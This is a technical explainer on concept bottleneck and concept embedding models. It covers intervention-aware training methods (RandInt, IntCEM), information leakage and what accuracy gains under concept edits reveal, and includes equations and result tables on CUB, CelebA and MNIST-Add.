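# Training concept models to respond to interventions, and what high intervention gains then show

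## Concept models, interventions, and why edits were read as a test

A concept model is a neural network that predicts in two stages. It first predicts a set of named, human-readable properties of the input, called concepts, such as "black wing" or "bone spur". It then uses its representations of those concepts to predict a label, such as the species of a bird or the severity of a patient's arthritis. Each concept has a known location in the network, so a person who notices a wrong one can supply the right value and rerun the second stage. This correction is called a concept intervention, or edit for short. The label the model predicts without any edits is its ordinary prediction.

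In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trace the idea of predicting attributes first to systems from 2009 for recognising faces and animals, which end-to-end networks soon overtook in accuracy. They revived the idea with a simple method that works with almost any network. It resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a loss that trains each unit to match its concept. They also made the first systematic study of what happens when someone edits those units.

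### Encoder, label predictor and two losses

Each training example is a triple (x, c, y) of an input x, a vector c of k concept annotations, and a label y. An encoder g maps the input to predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x), and a label predictor f maps those to a predicted label, ŷ = f(ĉ). A concept loss L_C measures the distance between ĉ and c, and a task loss L_Y measures the distance between ŷ and y. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the label predictor is meant to receive only the concept representations. The model needs annotations only during training.

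Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the two parts:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from the input, and f learns to predict the label from the *true* concepts. The two parts meet only at test time, when f receives predicted values for the first time.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from the concepts that g predicts.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}(g_j(x), c_j)$, where λ sets the weight of the concepts against the label.

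The joint model becomes a standard network with no concept supervision as λ goes to zero, and approaches the sequential model as λ grows without limit. Only joint training lets the task loss update the encoder and so change the concept values. This helps ordinary accuracy. On bird photographs, the joint model of Koh and colleagues had an error of 19.9%, compared with 24.3% for the sequential model, 24.0% for the independent model and 17.5% for a standard network.

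The birds come from CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Its concepts are 112 binary attributes, which fall into 28 groups of mutually exclusive values such as wing colours. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits. Researchers combine eight binary attributes into 256 classes and give the model only six of the eight as concepts. *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) used both datasets alongside MNIST-Add, a task in which the model receives twelve handwritten digits, which serve as the concepts, and predicts whether their sum reaches half of the maximum. Koh and colleagues also graded arthritis in knee x-rays on a four-level scale, with ten clinical findings as concepts.

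### What an edit does in each design

The simplest CBM uses a sigmoid function to represent each concept as one number between 0 and 1. An edit overwrites that number with 0 or 1, discarding any other information it held, and the label predictor recomputes its output.

Many CBMs instead pass on the logit, the unbounded score before the sigmoid, because this makes training easier. An edit then cannot copy in the true value, since no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 1. Koh and colleagues therefore set the logit to its 95th percentile over the training data when the concept is present and to its 5th percentile when it is absent, a choice they describe as ad hoc.

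The concept embedding model (CEM), which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced, gives each concept two vectors in place of one number. The vector ĉᵢ⁺ stands for "concept i is present" and ĉᵢ⁻ for "concept i is absent". The network computes both from the input, so they differ from one photograph to the next. A scoring function reads the pair and outputs a probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present, and the label predictor receives the mixture

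$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\,\hat{c}_i^{+} + (1-\hat{p}_i)\,\hat{c}_i^{-}.$$

An edit changes only the mixing weight. Suppose the model gives "white wing" a probability of 0.1, and a birdwatcher who knows the wing is white corrects it to 1. The label predictor's input for that concept changes from 0.1 ĉᵢ⁺ + 0.9 ĉᵢ⁻ to ĉᵢ⁺. The network still computed ĉᵢ⁺ from this photograph, so the vector may contain a good deal of information about the bird besides the colour of its wing.

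The same formula describes the scalar designs. Replacing the two vectors with the fixed numbers 1 and 0 gives a sigmoid CBM, and replacing them with the two percentiles gives a logit CBM. The CEM differs because its two vectors depend on the input.

A hybrid CBM has the k concept units of an ordinary CBM plus extra units tied to no concept, which also feed the label predictor. An edit overwrites the concept units and leaves the extra ones unchanged. If the label predictor gets its information about wing colour from the extra units, correcting the wing-colour unit will have little effect on the predicted label.

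### Curves, gains and what a concept unit can carry

To measure the response to edits, researchers plot task accuracy against the number of concepts edited, which gives the intervention curve. The intervention gain is the accuracy with edits minus the accuracy without them. In nearly all of these experiments, a program supplies the expert's corrections by reading the true values from the dataset's annotations. On CUB, it corrects a whole group of concepts at once, because a person who can see that a wing is red also knows that it is not black. The order of the edits may be fixed in advance, random, or chosen by a policy that picks the most useful concept next. The order affects the middle of the curve but not its end, where every concept is correct.

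The gain from intervention depends on a model's accuracy before intervention as well as after it, and a model that starts with low accuracy has more room to improve. In the tables of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, correcting every concept raises the accuracy of an independent CBM on CUB from 60.25% to 98.97%, and that of a joint CBM with logits from 78.16% to 95.03%. The first gain is more than twice the second, although the final accuracies are within four points of each other.

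Leakage is information in a concept's representation beyond what the true concept label carries. Suppose a model outputs 0.80 for "black wing" on every crow and 0.95 on every raven. Both values round to "yes", so the concept accuracy is perfect, but the exact value reveals the species. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the condition using mutual information, a measure of how much information one variable carries about another. A representation Ĉᵢ leaks about the task when it carries more information about the task label Y than the true concept Cᵢ does, or I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). It leaks about another concept Cⱼ when I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

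*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect in a small example with two binary concepts and a label that is positive when either concept is present. An independently trained model with binary concept values produced values for the first concept that clustered near 0 and 1, much as the true values do, except for a group of uncertain cases near 0.5. A jointly trained model with λ = 0.01 produced values for the same concept that followed the label more closely than the concept. When the experimenters corrected concepts, the models with more leakage performed worse.

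A concept set is incomplete when it lacks some of the information needed to predict the label. Formally, a set is complete when I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, meaning the input adds almost nothing about the label once the concepts are known. The CelebA concept set is incomplete by design because it omits two of the eight attributes that define the classes. Researchers also make an incomplete version of CUB by keeping only 22 attributes, from 7 of the 28 attribute groups.

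An incomplete concept set encourages leakage, because a model needs other information to exceed the accuracy the concepts allow. On incomplete CUB, the independent CBM of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reached 69.54% accuracy when it received all 22 true attributes, while a CEM reached 75.52% with no edits. The CEM's bottleneck must therefore hold more information about the species than a linear predictor can get from the attribute labels.

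### Why a gain counted as evidence

The case for reading edits as a test starts with the weaknesses of two alternatives. One is to train a standard network and then look for concepts inside it with a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from the network's internal activations. Koh and colleagues point out that even if a probe succeeds in finding a concept, such as a narrow joint space, the final prediction may not depend on it, and it is unclear how to change that concept in the activations without changing others. The other alternative is a network with two separate outputs, one for concepts and one for the label. Its concept predictions may be excellent, but overwriting them cannot change the label, because the network does not compute the label from them.

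A bottleneck model is built so that the input can affect the label only through the predicted concepts, ĉ. If replacing wrong concept values with true ones also corrects wrong labels, it seems natural to conclude that the label predictor uses "black wing" roughly as a birdwatcher would. One can then explain predictions with statements such as "had the model not seen a narrow joint space, it would not have predicted severe arthritis". These statements are only about the model and imply nothing about whether narrowing a real joint would worsen the disease.

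Koh and colleagues set two conditions. The predicted concepts must match the true ones well, or an edit has no clear meaning. There must also be no side channel from the input to the label, because it might carry the same concept and make it impossible to cleanly edit that concept alone. Early results looked good where these conditions held. On the knee x-rays, correcting just two of the ten findings reduced the root mean squared error of the predicted grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

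This reading is still in use. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the response to edits an "operational test" of whether a model correctly uses concepts when it predicts. The test is meant to distinguish models that reason from their concepts from models whose concept predictions don't affect the label. Parisini and colleagues call differences in performance under edits "the only robust indicator of interpretability in a CBM", but they treat the indicator as one-sided. In their account, a fall in accuracy under correct edits proves leakage, but a rise doesn't rule it out. They deny that the response to edits measures interpretability at all in CEMs.

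The test was persuasive in large part because most of these models had not been trained on edits. A sequential or joint CBM trains its label predictor entirely on predicted concepts. If the predictor also works well with true concepts, it does so without having been trained on them, and the most likely explanation is that it was already using the predicted values as information about the bird. This argument never applied as well to the independent CBM, whose label predictor is trained on true concepts, so fully edited inputs are the kind it was trained on.

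### Ordinary training does not secure the response

Some of the earliest concept models did not improve when their concepts were edited. When Koh and colleagues gave the concepts too little weight on the x-ray task (λ = 0.01), replacing predicted findings with true ones slightly increased the error. On CUB, their joint model that passed logits to the label predictor did not improve under edits either. A joint model that passed sigmoid values did improve, but its error without edits was higher, at 22.4% against 19.9%. On the x-ray task, edits also helped less when they replaced the small multi-layer label predictor with a linear one, even though task and concept accuracy before the edits were similar. They had no explanation for this.

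Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues later tested the same kinds of model on a wider range of tasks. The table gives averages over five training runs, with the edited groups chosen at random. The MNIST-Add rows show AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones (50 is chance, 100 is perfect). The CUB rows show accuracy in per cent.

| Model and task | No edits | 25% of groups | 50% | 75% | 100% |
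|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM, logits, MNIST-Add | 86.09 | 79.86 | 80.69 | 81.31 | 81.92 |
| Joint CBM, sigmoid, MNIST-Add | 79.25 | 86.47 | 88.66 | 91.24 | 94.84 |
| Independent CBM, MNIST-Add | 87.66 | 84.11 | 85.71 | 86.97 | 88.43 |
| Joint CBM, logits, incomplete CUB | 68.42 | 62.97 | 56.30 | 57.39 | 65.25 |
| Joint CBM, sigmoid, incomplete CUB | 59.73 | 60.94 | 66.12 | 71.54 | 76.72 |
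| Joint CBM, logits, complete CUB | 78.16 | 81.76 | 86.37 | 91.18 | 95.03 |

The most striking result is in the first row, where the logit model does worse on MNIST-Add with all twelve true digits than with its own imperfect predictions of them, even though the digits fully determine the answer. On incomplete CUB, the same design loses twelve points when half of the groups are correct. The exact size of that drop is uncertain because the training runs vary widely, with standard deviations of about seven or eight points.

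The ordinary predictions of these logit models must depend on the values in their concept units, since the models have no other route to the label. But the label predictor has apparently learned to use something other than the plain concept in those units. Leakage is one likely reason, since overwriting a logit destroys any extra information it held. Unfamiliar input is another, since a label predictor trained only on predicted logits may handle a row of 5th and 95th percentiles badly. The independent CBM's results suggest that leakage is not the only cause. Its label predictor was trained without predicted values, so it cannot have learned to exploit leaked information, yet it still loses more than three points when a quarter of the digits are correct.

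Designs that preserve leaked information can also fail by barely responding to edits. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported in 2022 that edits had little effect on the accuracy of hybrid CBMs, which were highly accurate without them. Espinosa Zarlenga found that several leaky models trained without edits stopped improving under edits on incomplete CUB. On complete CUB they did improve, though less than an independent CBM, and a CEM trained without edits improved only slightly. The same architecture can therefore pass or fail the test depending on how complete the concept annotations are.

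In their 2023 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute such failures to the training objective. They argue that the usual losses do not reward a CBM for responding well to a correction, so whether it does is partly luck. They therefore propose including edited forward passes in the loss, which is called intervention-aware training. CEM training had already done this in part through RandInt, which replaces a random subset of predicted concepts with their true values at each training step.

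Training a model to respond to edits is sensible for anyone who wants a model that experts can correct, but it also changes what the test can show. Reliance means that the model's ordinary predictions depend on the concept values it predicted. Edit-following means that its predictions change correctly when somebody edits the concepts, whatever drives the ordinary predictions. Edit-following was at least some evidence of reliance when models weren't trained for it. Once they are, it is unclear what the response to edits still measures.

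## Random concept replacement during training

RandInt is the simplest form of intervention-aware training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced it in 2022 together with the CEM to make the model respond better when someone corrects a concept at test time. RandInt needs no new data because the training set already contains the true concept values.

### The algorithm and its loss

One training step on an image x, with concept annotations c and label y, runs as follows:

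1. The encoder computes a probability p̂ᵢ for each of the k concepts and, in a CEM, the two vectors for each concept.
2. The program draws a mask μ of k zeros and ones. Each entry is 1 with probability p_int, independently of the others.
3. Wherever μᵢ = 1, the true value cᵢ replaces p̂ᵢ.
4. The label predictor computes a label from the result, and the task loss compares it with y. The concept loss still compares the original p̂ with c.
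5. Gradient descent updates the whole network.

The 2022 and 2023 experiments set p_int to 0.25, also the default in the code that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues released. At test time there is no mask, and the model uses its own predictions unless a person edits them.

Write |μ| for the number of edited concepts and ĉ(μ) for the bottleneck after step 3. The loss averages over all the masks that the program could have drawn:

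$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\Big[\sum_{\mu \in \{0,1\}^k} p_{int}^{|\mu|}\,(1-p_{int})^{k-|\mu|}\; L_Y\big(f(\hat{c}(\mu)),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda\, L_C(\hat{p}, c)\Big]$$

The sum has 2ᵏ terms, and each training step samples one of them. The all-zero mask gives the loss on the ordinary prediction, and the all-one mask gives the loss when every concept is set to its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare RandInt to dropout, which switches off random units during training and in effect averages over a very large family of networks.

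### One step with three concepts

Suppose the image shows a raven, and a sigmoid CBM uses three concepts to estimate the probability that the bird is a raven. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each concept and edits the concept if the number is below 0.25.

| Concept | True value | Prediction | Random number | Value passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wing | 1 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.9 |
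| Large bill | 1 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1 |
| White belly | 0 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.2 |

Suppose the label predictor computes a score by adding the wing value and twice the bill value, then subtracting the belly value and 1, and puts the score through a sigmoid. With the model's own predictions, the score is 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.3, which gives a 57% probability of a raven and a task loss of 0.55. With the edit, the score is 1.7, the probability is 85%, and the update uses the resulting loss of 0.17.

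The edit also changes what the encoder learns from the task. The gradient of the task loss is −0.15 for the wing prediction and +0.15 for the belly prediction, so the update pushes the first up and the second down. For the bill prediction the gradient is zero, because the predicted label no longer depends on the 0.3. Without the edit it would have been −0.85, the largest of the three. Only the concept loss still corrects the encoder's bill prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues described this in 2023 as a gradient-blocking operation, because no task gradient passes back through a scalar concept once a fixed number overwrites it.

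In a CEM, the task gradient still reaches part of the concept model after an edit. Suppose the concept "large bill" is present, its predicted probability is 0.3, and its two vectors are ĉ⁺ = (2, 1) for "present" and ĉ⁻ = (0, −1) for "absent". Without an edit, the label predictor receives 0.3 ĉ⁺ + 0.7 ĉ⁻ = (0.6, −0.4), and the task gradient goes to both vectors, with weights 0.3 and 0.7, and to the probability. With the edit, the label predictor receives (2, 1), and the task gradient for this concept goes only to ĉ⁺. The task loss therefore trains ĉ⁺ whenever the concept is present and edited, even if the predicted probability was close to 0. The concept loss trains both vectors in either case.

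### How often training includes an unedited pass

An ordinary prediction at test time uses the all-zero mask, meaning that no concepts are replaced. If training replaces each of the k concepts independently with probability p_int, this mask occurs with probability (1 − p_int)ᵏ, which falls quickly as k grows.

| Setting, with p_int = 0.25 | Independent draws | Chance of an unedited pass |
|---|---|---|
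| The example above | 3 | 42% |
| CelebA | 6 | 18% |
| Incomplete CUB | 22 | 0.2% |
| CUB, if one draw covered each group | 28 | 0.03% |
| CUB, with one draw for each concept | 112 | about 1 in 100 trillion |

The last row applies to the CEM on complete CUB. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give a formula that selects each concept independently, and they describe the implementation as a simple random mask over the vector of concept probabilities. CUB has about 6,000 training images, and training lasted at most 300 epochs (passes through the data), so the model processed fewer than two million images in all, counting repeats. Almost certainly, at least one concept was replaced every time the model processed an image. If the program had drawn one mask entry for each of the 28 concept groups instead, the model would have processed an image with no replacements a few hundred times.

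Selecting concepts one by one during training also produces edits unlike those in the tests, which correct a whole group at once. In a group of four mutually exclusive wing colours, RandInt replaces all four values in only 0.4% of training passes. The 2023 intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM) instead selects concepts by group for its initial mask, to imitate how people will edit the model's concepts.

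In practice the lack of unedited passes matters less than these figures suggest. In a CEM, editing concept i moves the label predictor's input by

$$(c_i - \hat{p}_i)\,(\hat{c}_i^{+} - \hat{c}_i^{-}).$$

If the concept is present and the model already gives it a probability of 0.99, the edit moves the input by only 1% of the distance between the two vectors. The gradients are also similar, because even without an edit, 99% of the direct task gradient goes to ĉ⁺, and little of the gradient to the probability passes through the sigmoid, which is almost flat near 1. As the concept predictions on the training images become accurate, edited and unedited passes become nearly the same computation, and RandInt trains the ordinary prediction almost as directly as standard training would. The same holds for a sigmoid CBM, but not necessarily for a logit CBM, where a correct logit can still be far from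 the percentile that replaces it.

Training passes still differ from ordinary test-time predictions where the model gets concepts wrong. During training, RandInt removes about a quarter of the concept errors before they reach the label predictor, while an ordinary prediction at test time contains all of them. The model therefore also learns to respond to real corrections mostly from its own mistakes, which become rarer on the training images as training goes on.

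Espinosa Zarlenga wrote in 2026 that RandInt's random edits approximate, in expectation, the full-intervention loss L_int, which is the task loss after every concept is set to its true value. But with six concepts, the program replaces all of them in only one of every 4,096 passes on average, and with 112 it effectively never does. The approximation works only if the concepts that RandInt leaves alone are already nearly correct, so that a partial edit gives almost the same input as a full one.

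### Results in concept embedding models

The 2022 experiments covered three small synthetic tasks and two image datasets, complete CUB and CelebA, and tested edits on the image datasets. Every model used a ResNet-34 image network followed by a linear label predictor, and each CEM vector had 16 numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained each model five times with different random seeds. They then corrected a growing random selection of concepts, using the same selection for every type of model with the same seed.

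CEMs trained with RandInt improved significantly more under correct edits than CEMs trained without it. On CelebA, they also outperformed the scalar CBMs when most of the concepts were correct. Once all six values are correct, a scalar CBM cannot separate the four classes that share those values, because all their images give the label predictor the same input. A CEM still can, because its vectors differ between photographs.

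On complete CUB, however, the jointly and independently trained sigmoid CBMs tended to gain more from correct edits than the CEM did, even though only the CEM was trained with RandInt. RandInt made CEMs more responsive than CEMs trained without it, but it did not make them the most responsive design where the concepts already determined the label.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose p_int by training CEMs on CUB with a range of values and comparing them on validation images. Higher values slightly lowered the accuracy of ordinary predictions but raised accuracy after edits by much more, so the larger intervention gain came almost entirely from higher accuracy after edits. The improvement levelled off at around 0.25, so they used that value on every dataset. RandInt added no significant training time, since drawing and applying a mask takes little computation.

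The effect of RandInt is clearer when the concept set is incomplete. On incomplete CUB, Espinosa Zarlenga found that a CEM trained with RandInt kept improving as he corrected more concepts, while a CEM trained without it did not improve. The two models have the same architecture, so the two-vector design alone does not produce this improvement.

### Results in scalar and hybrid models

RandInt can be used with any concept model. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained their scalar and hybrid CBMs with it, again with a replacement probability of 0.25, but most of the benefit disappeared. The standard CBMs improved slightly under edits on CUB, while RandInt seemed to make them worse on CelebA.

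Their explanation is that RandInt acts much like ordinary dropout in a scalar model. If the concepts do not determine the label, random replacement may train the label predictor to depend less on any single concept, so correcting one changes its prediction less. In a CEM, training on the task can still adjust the vector that the edit selects and make it more useful. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it separately from other differences between the designs, such as the CEM's much larger bottleneck.

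The hybrid CBMs are a closer comparison because their bottlenecks were the same total size as those of the CEMs. They had 112 concept units and 1,680 extra units on CUB, and 6 concept units and 90 extra units on CelebA. Without edits, accuracy on CelebA was almost identical, at 30.24% for the hybrid model and 30.63% for the CEM. But under edits, the hybrid models were much less accurate than the CEMs, even when trained with RandInt.

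This is likely because the mask never applies to the extra units. If those units already identify the species, the model can achieve a low task loss under every mask without using the concept units, so random edits do little to train the label predictor to use them.

A hybrid model can learn to follow edits if training puts enough weight on them, so the failure is not a fixed property of the architecture. In 2026 Espinosa Zarlenga made hybrid CBMs with 500 extra units highly responsive by giving L_int a strong weight. His models used incomplete CUB and the earlier ones did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the loss.

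### Independent training as the extreme case

Raising p_int to 1 replaces every concept with its true value in every training pass. For a sigmoid CBM, this is the same as independent training, because the task loss no longer reaches the encoder and the label predictor is trained only on true concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues expected a CBM with RandInt to behave more like an independent one as p_int approaches 1, at least with a complete concept set. A CEM at p_int = 1 would still differ from an independent CBM, because the task loss would shape the vector that matches each true value.

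Independent training never includes predictions made without interventions, which can make those predictions less accurate. In 2023 experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, the independent CBM reached 60.25% accuracy on complete CUB, compared with 74.95% for a joint sigmoid CBM and 79.00% for a CEM with RandInt. Part of that gap comes from the encoder, since the independent model also predicted concepts less well, with a mean AUC of 89.85 against 93.76 for the joint sigmoid model.

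The comparison is cleaner on incomplete CUB, where the independent and joint sigmoid models predicted concepts about equally well (93.65 and 93.58) but had ordinary accuracies of 44.82% and 59.73%. Joint training lets the label predictor adapt to the values it will receive and lets those values carry extra information about the label. Both effects probably contribute to the 15-point gap. The accuracy lost through independent training also varies a good deal between implementations. In the original experiments on complete CUB, the independent model was less than two percentage points behind the joint sigmoid model.

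With a replacement probability of 0.25, RandInt avoids most of this drawback because three-quarters of the concept values in a typical training pass are still the model's own predictions. The label predictor therefore trains on uncertain and mistaken values as well as true ones.

### Two criticisms of uniform random edits

In 2023 Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argued that RandInt leaves out two things that matter when a person uses the model.

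They first object that an error made after five corrections adds as much to the loss as an equally confident error made after none, and conclude that CEMs lack an incentive to do better with more feedback. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the task loss already rewards a model for using a true concept value whenever it improves the prediction. In the raven example, the loss would not have fallen from 0.55 to 0.17 if the label predictor had ignored the bill. But the reward is small if the model can get the same information elsewhere, as in a hybrid CBM, and RandInt adds no penalty to compensate.

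They also object that RandInt treats all concepts as equally likely to be edited. A birdwatcher who has time to answer three questions about a photograph should get the three whose answers would help most, and these differ between photographs. Uniform sampling edits concepts that the model already predicts well, or that barely affect the label, as often as more useful ones. IntCEM addresses both objections by learning which concepts to request and by penalising errors more heavily when they occur after the edits.

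## Learning which concepts to request: intervention-aware concept embedding models

An IntCEM is a CEM with a small extra network, the request policy ψ, that chooses which concept a person should correct next. The policy takes the current bottleneck ĉ and a mask μ marking the concepts that already have their true values, and outputs a probability for each concept. Where concepts form groups, as on CUB, it chooses among groups. At test time a person can follow or ignore its suggestions, because the rest of the model makes predictions the same way a CEM does. On CUB, the policy increases the number of parameters by about 1%.

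### One training step

RandInt draws one mask for each image and makes one label prediction. An IntCEM training step also begins with a random mask, but it adds a sequence of further edits and predicts the label twice:

1. The encoder computes a probability and two vectors for each concept. It needs to run only once, because later edits change only the mixing weights.
2. The program draws an initial mask μ⁽⁰⁾, which includes each concept group with probability 0.25, and puts in the true values for those groups. The label predictor makes its first prediction.
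3. The program draws the number of further edits, T, with equal probability from the whole numbers between 1 and T_max.
4. For each edit t from 1 to T, the policy reads the current bottleneck and mask and assigns a probability to every group. The program samples one group, puts in its true values and adds it to the mask.
5. The label predictor makes a second prediction from the final bottleneck.
6. Gradient descent updates the encoder, the label predictor and the policy together.

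The limit T_max starts at 2 and grows by 0.5% with each update until it reaches 6, which takes about 220 updates, or roughly twelve passes through the CUB training images. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose this slow start so that the model would learn meaningful concepts before much of the training went toward the policy.

### Passing gradients through a choice

In step 4, choosing one group is a discrete event, so a tiny change in the policy's probabilities usually leaves the choice unchanged, and the gradient is zero. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore use the Gumbel-Softmax, a standard method for sampling from a list of options that lets gradients pass through.

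Let ωᵢ be the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to option i. The program draws a number uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each option, turns it into noise hᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), and computes

$$s_i = \frac{\exp((\omega_i + h_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\omega_j + h_j)/\tau)}.$$

The program selects the option with the largest sᵢ, and over many draws it selects each option at a rate that matches its probability. The temperature τ, which is always 1 here, controls how close s comes to a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For the prediction, the program rounds s to exactly such a vector so that the model receives a complete edit. For the gradient, it ignores the rounding and differentiates the smooth values. If it selects a group that already has its true values, nothing changes.

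The gradient also has to get from the bottleneck back to the mask. With a mask, the mixture for concept i in a CEM becomes

$$\hat{c}_i = w_i\,\hat{c}_i^{+} + (1-w_i)\,\hat{c}_i^{-}, \qquad w_i = \mu_i c_i + (1-\mu_i)\,\hat{p}_i,$$

where cᵢ is the true value and p̂ᵢ the predicted probability. Differentiating with respect to the mask entry gives

$$\frac{\partial \hat{c}_i}{\partial \mu_i} = (c_i - \hat{p}_i)(\hat{c}_i^{+} - \hat{c}_i^{-}),$$

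which is also the distance that a full edit moves the label predictor's input. The policy therefore gets a strong signal about a concept only if the model has predicted it badly and the difference between its two vectors matters for the label.

### The three losses

The total loss for one image is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{roll}\,L_{roll} + L_{pred} + \lambda_{concept}\,L_{concept},$$

where the two λ values are weights that the experimenter sets.

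**Rollout loss.** L_roll teaches the policy to imitate Skyline, an oracle from work by Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*. Skyline knows the true label and all the true concept values. At each point it tries every possible next correction and picks the one that gives the true label the highest probability:

$$c_*(\mu) = \arg\max_{i}\; f\big(\tilde{g}(x, \mu \vee 1_i, c)\big)_y.$$

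Here g̃(x, μ, c) is the bottleneck for input x after the true values in c replace the predictions for every concept in the mask μ. The expression μ ∨ 1ᵢ means that mask with concept i added, and the subscript y picks out the probability that the label predictor f gives to the true label. Skyline is greedy, since it looks only one correction ahead. The rollout loss is the average cross-entropy between Skyline's choice and the policy's probabilities over the sequence:

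$$L_{roll} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \psi\big(\hat{c}^{(t-1)}, \mu^{(t-1)}\big)_{c_*(\mu^{(t-1)})}.$$

The superscript t − 1 denotes the bottleneck and mask just before edit t, and the subscript selects the probability ψ assigns to Skyline's choice.

In the earlier raven example, the model gave the true label a probability of 57%. Correcting only the wing would raise it to 60%, only the belly to 62%, and only the bill to 85%, so Skyline picks the bill. If the policy gave the bill a probability of 0.5, this step would contribute a loss of 0.69. The policy is not given the label, so how closely it can match Skyline depends on how well the bottleneck indicates which concepts are probably wrong and would change the prediction.

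**Prediction loss.** L_pred compares both label predictions with the true label and gives more weight to the one at the end:

$$L_{pred} = \frac{\mathrm{CE}\big(y, f(\tilde{g}(x,\mu^{(0)},c))\big) + \gamma^{T}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, f(\tilde{g}(x,\mu^{(T)},c))\big)}{1+\gamma^{T}}.$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, μ⁽ᵀ⁾ is the mask after all T edits, and γ is at least 1, set to 1.1 in the main experiments. Suppose the initial mask for the raven is empty and the policy requests the bill and then the belly. The cross-entropy loss is 0.55 at the start and 0.14 after both requests, and γ² = 1.21, so L_pred = (0.55 + 1.21 × 0.14) / 2.21 ≈ 0.33.

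This weighting was a response to the complaint that RandInt penalises an error after five corrections no more than an error after none. With γ = 1.1 the difference is mild: the final prediction gets 52% of the weight after one further edit and 64% after six. The choice of γ also seems to matter little. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues varied it between 0.5 and 2 on CUB, higher values gave slightly lower accuracy without edits and slightly higher accuracy after a few. Because the differences were small even though a final error counts for less than an initial one at γ = 0.5, the heavier penalty is unlikely to be the main reason why IntCEMs respond well.

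The initial random mask has usually put in some true concept values before the starting prediction is made, so that prediction isn't an ordinary one either. On CUB, the mask covers 7 of the 28 concept groups on average and is almost never empty.

**Concept loss.** L_concept is the usual cross-entropy between the true concepts and the model's own predictions, averaged over the k concepts:

$$L_{concept} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[c_i \log \hat{p}_i + (1-c_i)\log(1-\hat{p}_i)\big].$$

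As in RandInt, it uses the original p̂ᵢ. Only the other two losses train the policy.

On CUB, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used λ_concept = 5 and λ_roll = 1. They chose λ_roll from 5, 1 and 0.1 by the area under the intervention curve on validation images. This is a reasonable way to choose a model that people will correct, but it selects for the quantity that the experiments report, and the CEM had no comparable weight to tune.

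### Accuracy on complete CUB

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested IntCEM on five tasks: MNIST-Add, a version of MNIST-Add with labels for only eight of its twelve digits, CUB with complete and with incomplete concept sets, and CelebA. They compared it with a CEM of the same architecture trained with RandInt, two joint CBMs (sigmoid and logit), a sequential CBM, and an independent CBM, training every model from five random starting points. When they corrected randomly chosen groups of concepts, IntCEM was more accurate than all the other models on every task.

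The table gives mean accuracy in per cent on complete CUB.

| Model and choice of corrections | No edits | 25% of groups | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntCEM, own policy | 78.03 | 94.10 | 99.17 | 99.82 | 99.90 |
| IntCEM, random | 78.03 | 88.53 | 96.14 | 98.98 | 99.90 |
| CEM, random | 79.00 | 84.08 | 89.66 | 93.95 | 96.75 |
| Joint CBM, sigmoid, random | 74.95 | 83.18 | 92.28 | 95.73 | 96.42 |
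| Independent CBM, random | 60.25 | 79.96 | 92.19 | 96.97 | 98.97 |

Before any corrections, IntCEM is one percentage point less accurate than the CEM, so a better starting prediction cannot explain its lead afterward. Correcting seven randomly chosen concept groups raises IntCEM's accuracy by 10.5 points, about twice the CEM's gain of 5.1. When IntCEM's own policy chooses the seven groups, its gain is 16.1 points. When every concept is correct, IntCEM gets about 6 of the 5,794 test photographs wrong and the CEM about 190.

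The independent CBM has the largest total gain, at 38.7 points against 21.9 for IntCEM, because its accuracy starts so low. But IntCEM reaches the highest accuracy after edits while giving up little accuracy before them.

*When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) later reported a less favourable comparison between the official IntCEM and a matched CEM, both trained on BUS-BRA, a set of breast ultrasound images. Both models had the same encoder and the same random edits during training, but only IntCEM had its policy over six annotated fields and its rollout loss. From a fixed starting point, the main comparison gave no evidence that IntCEM training makes more useful corrections available. When each model started from its own prediction, IntCEM had the lower loss after correction, but most of that advantage was there before the correction. The CUB result does not have this problem, at least when measured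 by accuracy, but the ultrasound result is a reason to doubt that IntCEM's extra response to edits appears on every dataset.

### Comparing request policies

A model that responds well only to the corrections it requests would be of limited use, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested IntCEMs and CEMs with other policies for ordering the corrections. Two of these policies use the same order for every image, one picks concept groups at random, and the rest adapt the order to each image. The table shows accuracy on CUB with a quarter of the groups corrected.

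| Request policy | What it asks about first | IntCEM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation error (fixed order) | Concepts the model most often gets wrong on validation images | 86.91 | 84.81 |
| Random | Any remaining group | 88.53 | 84.08 |
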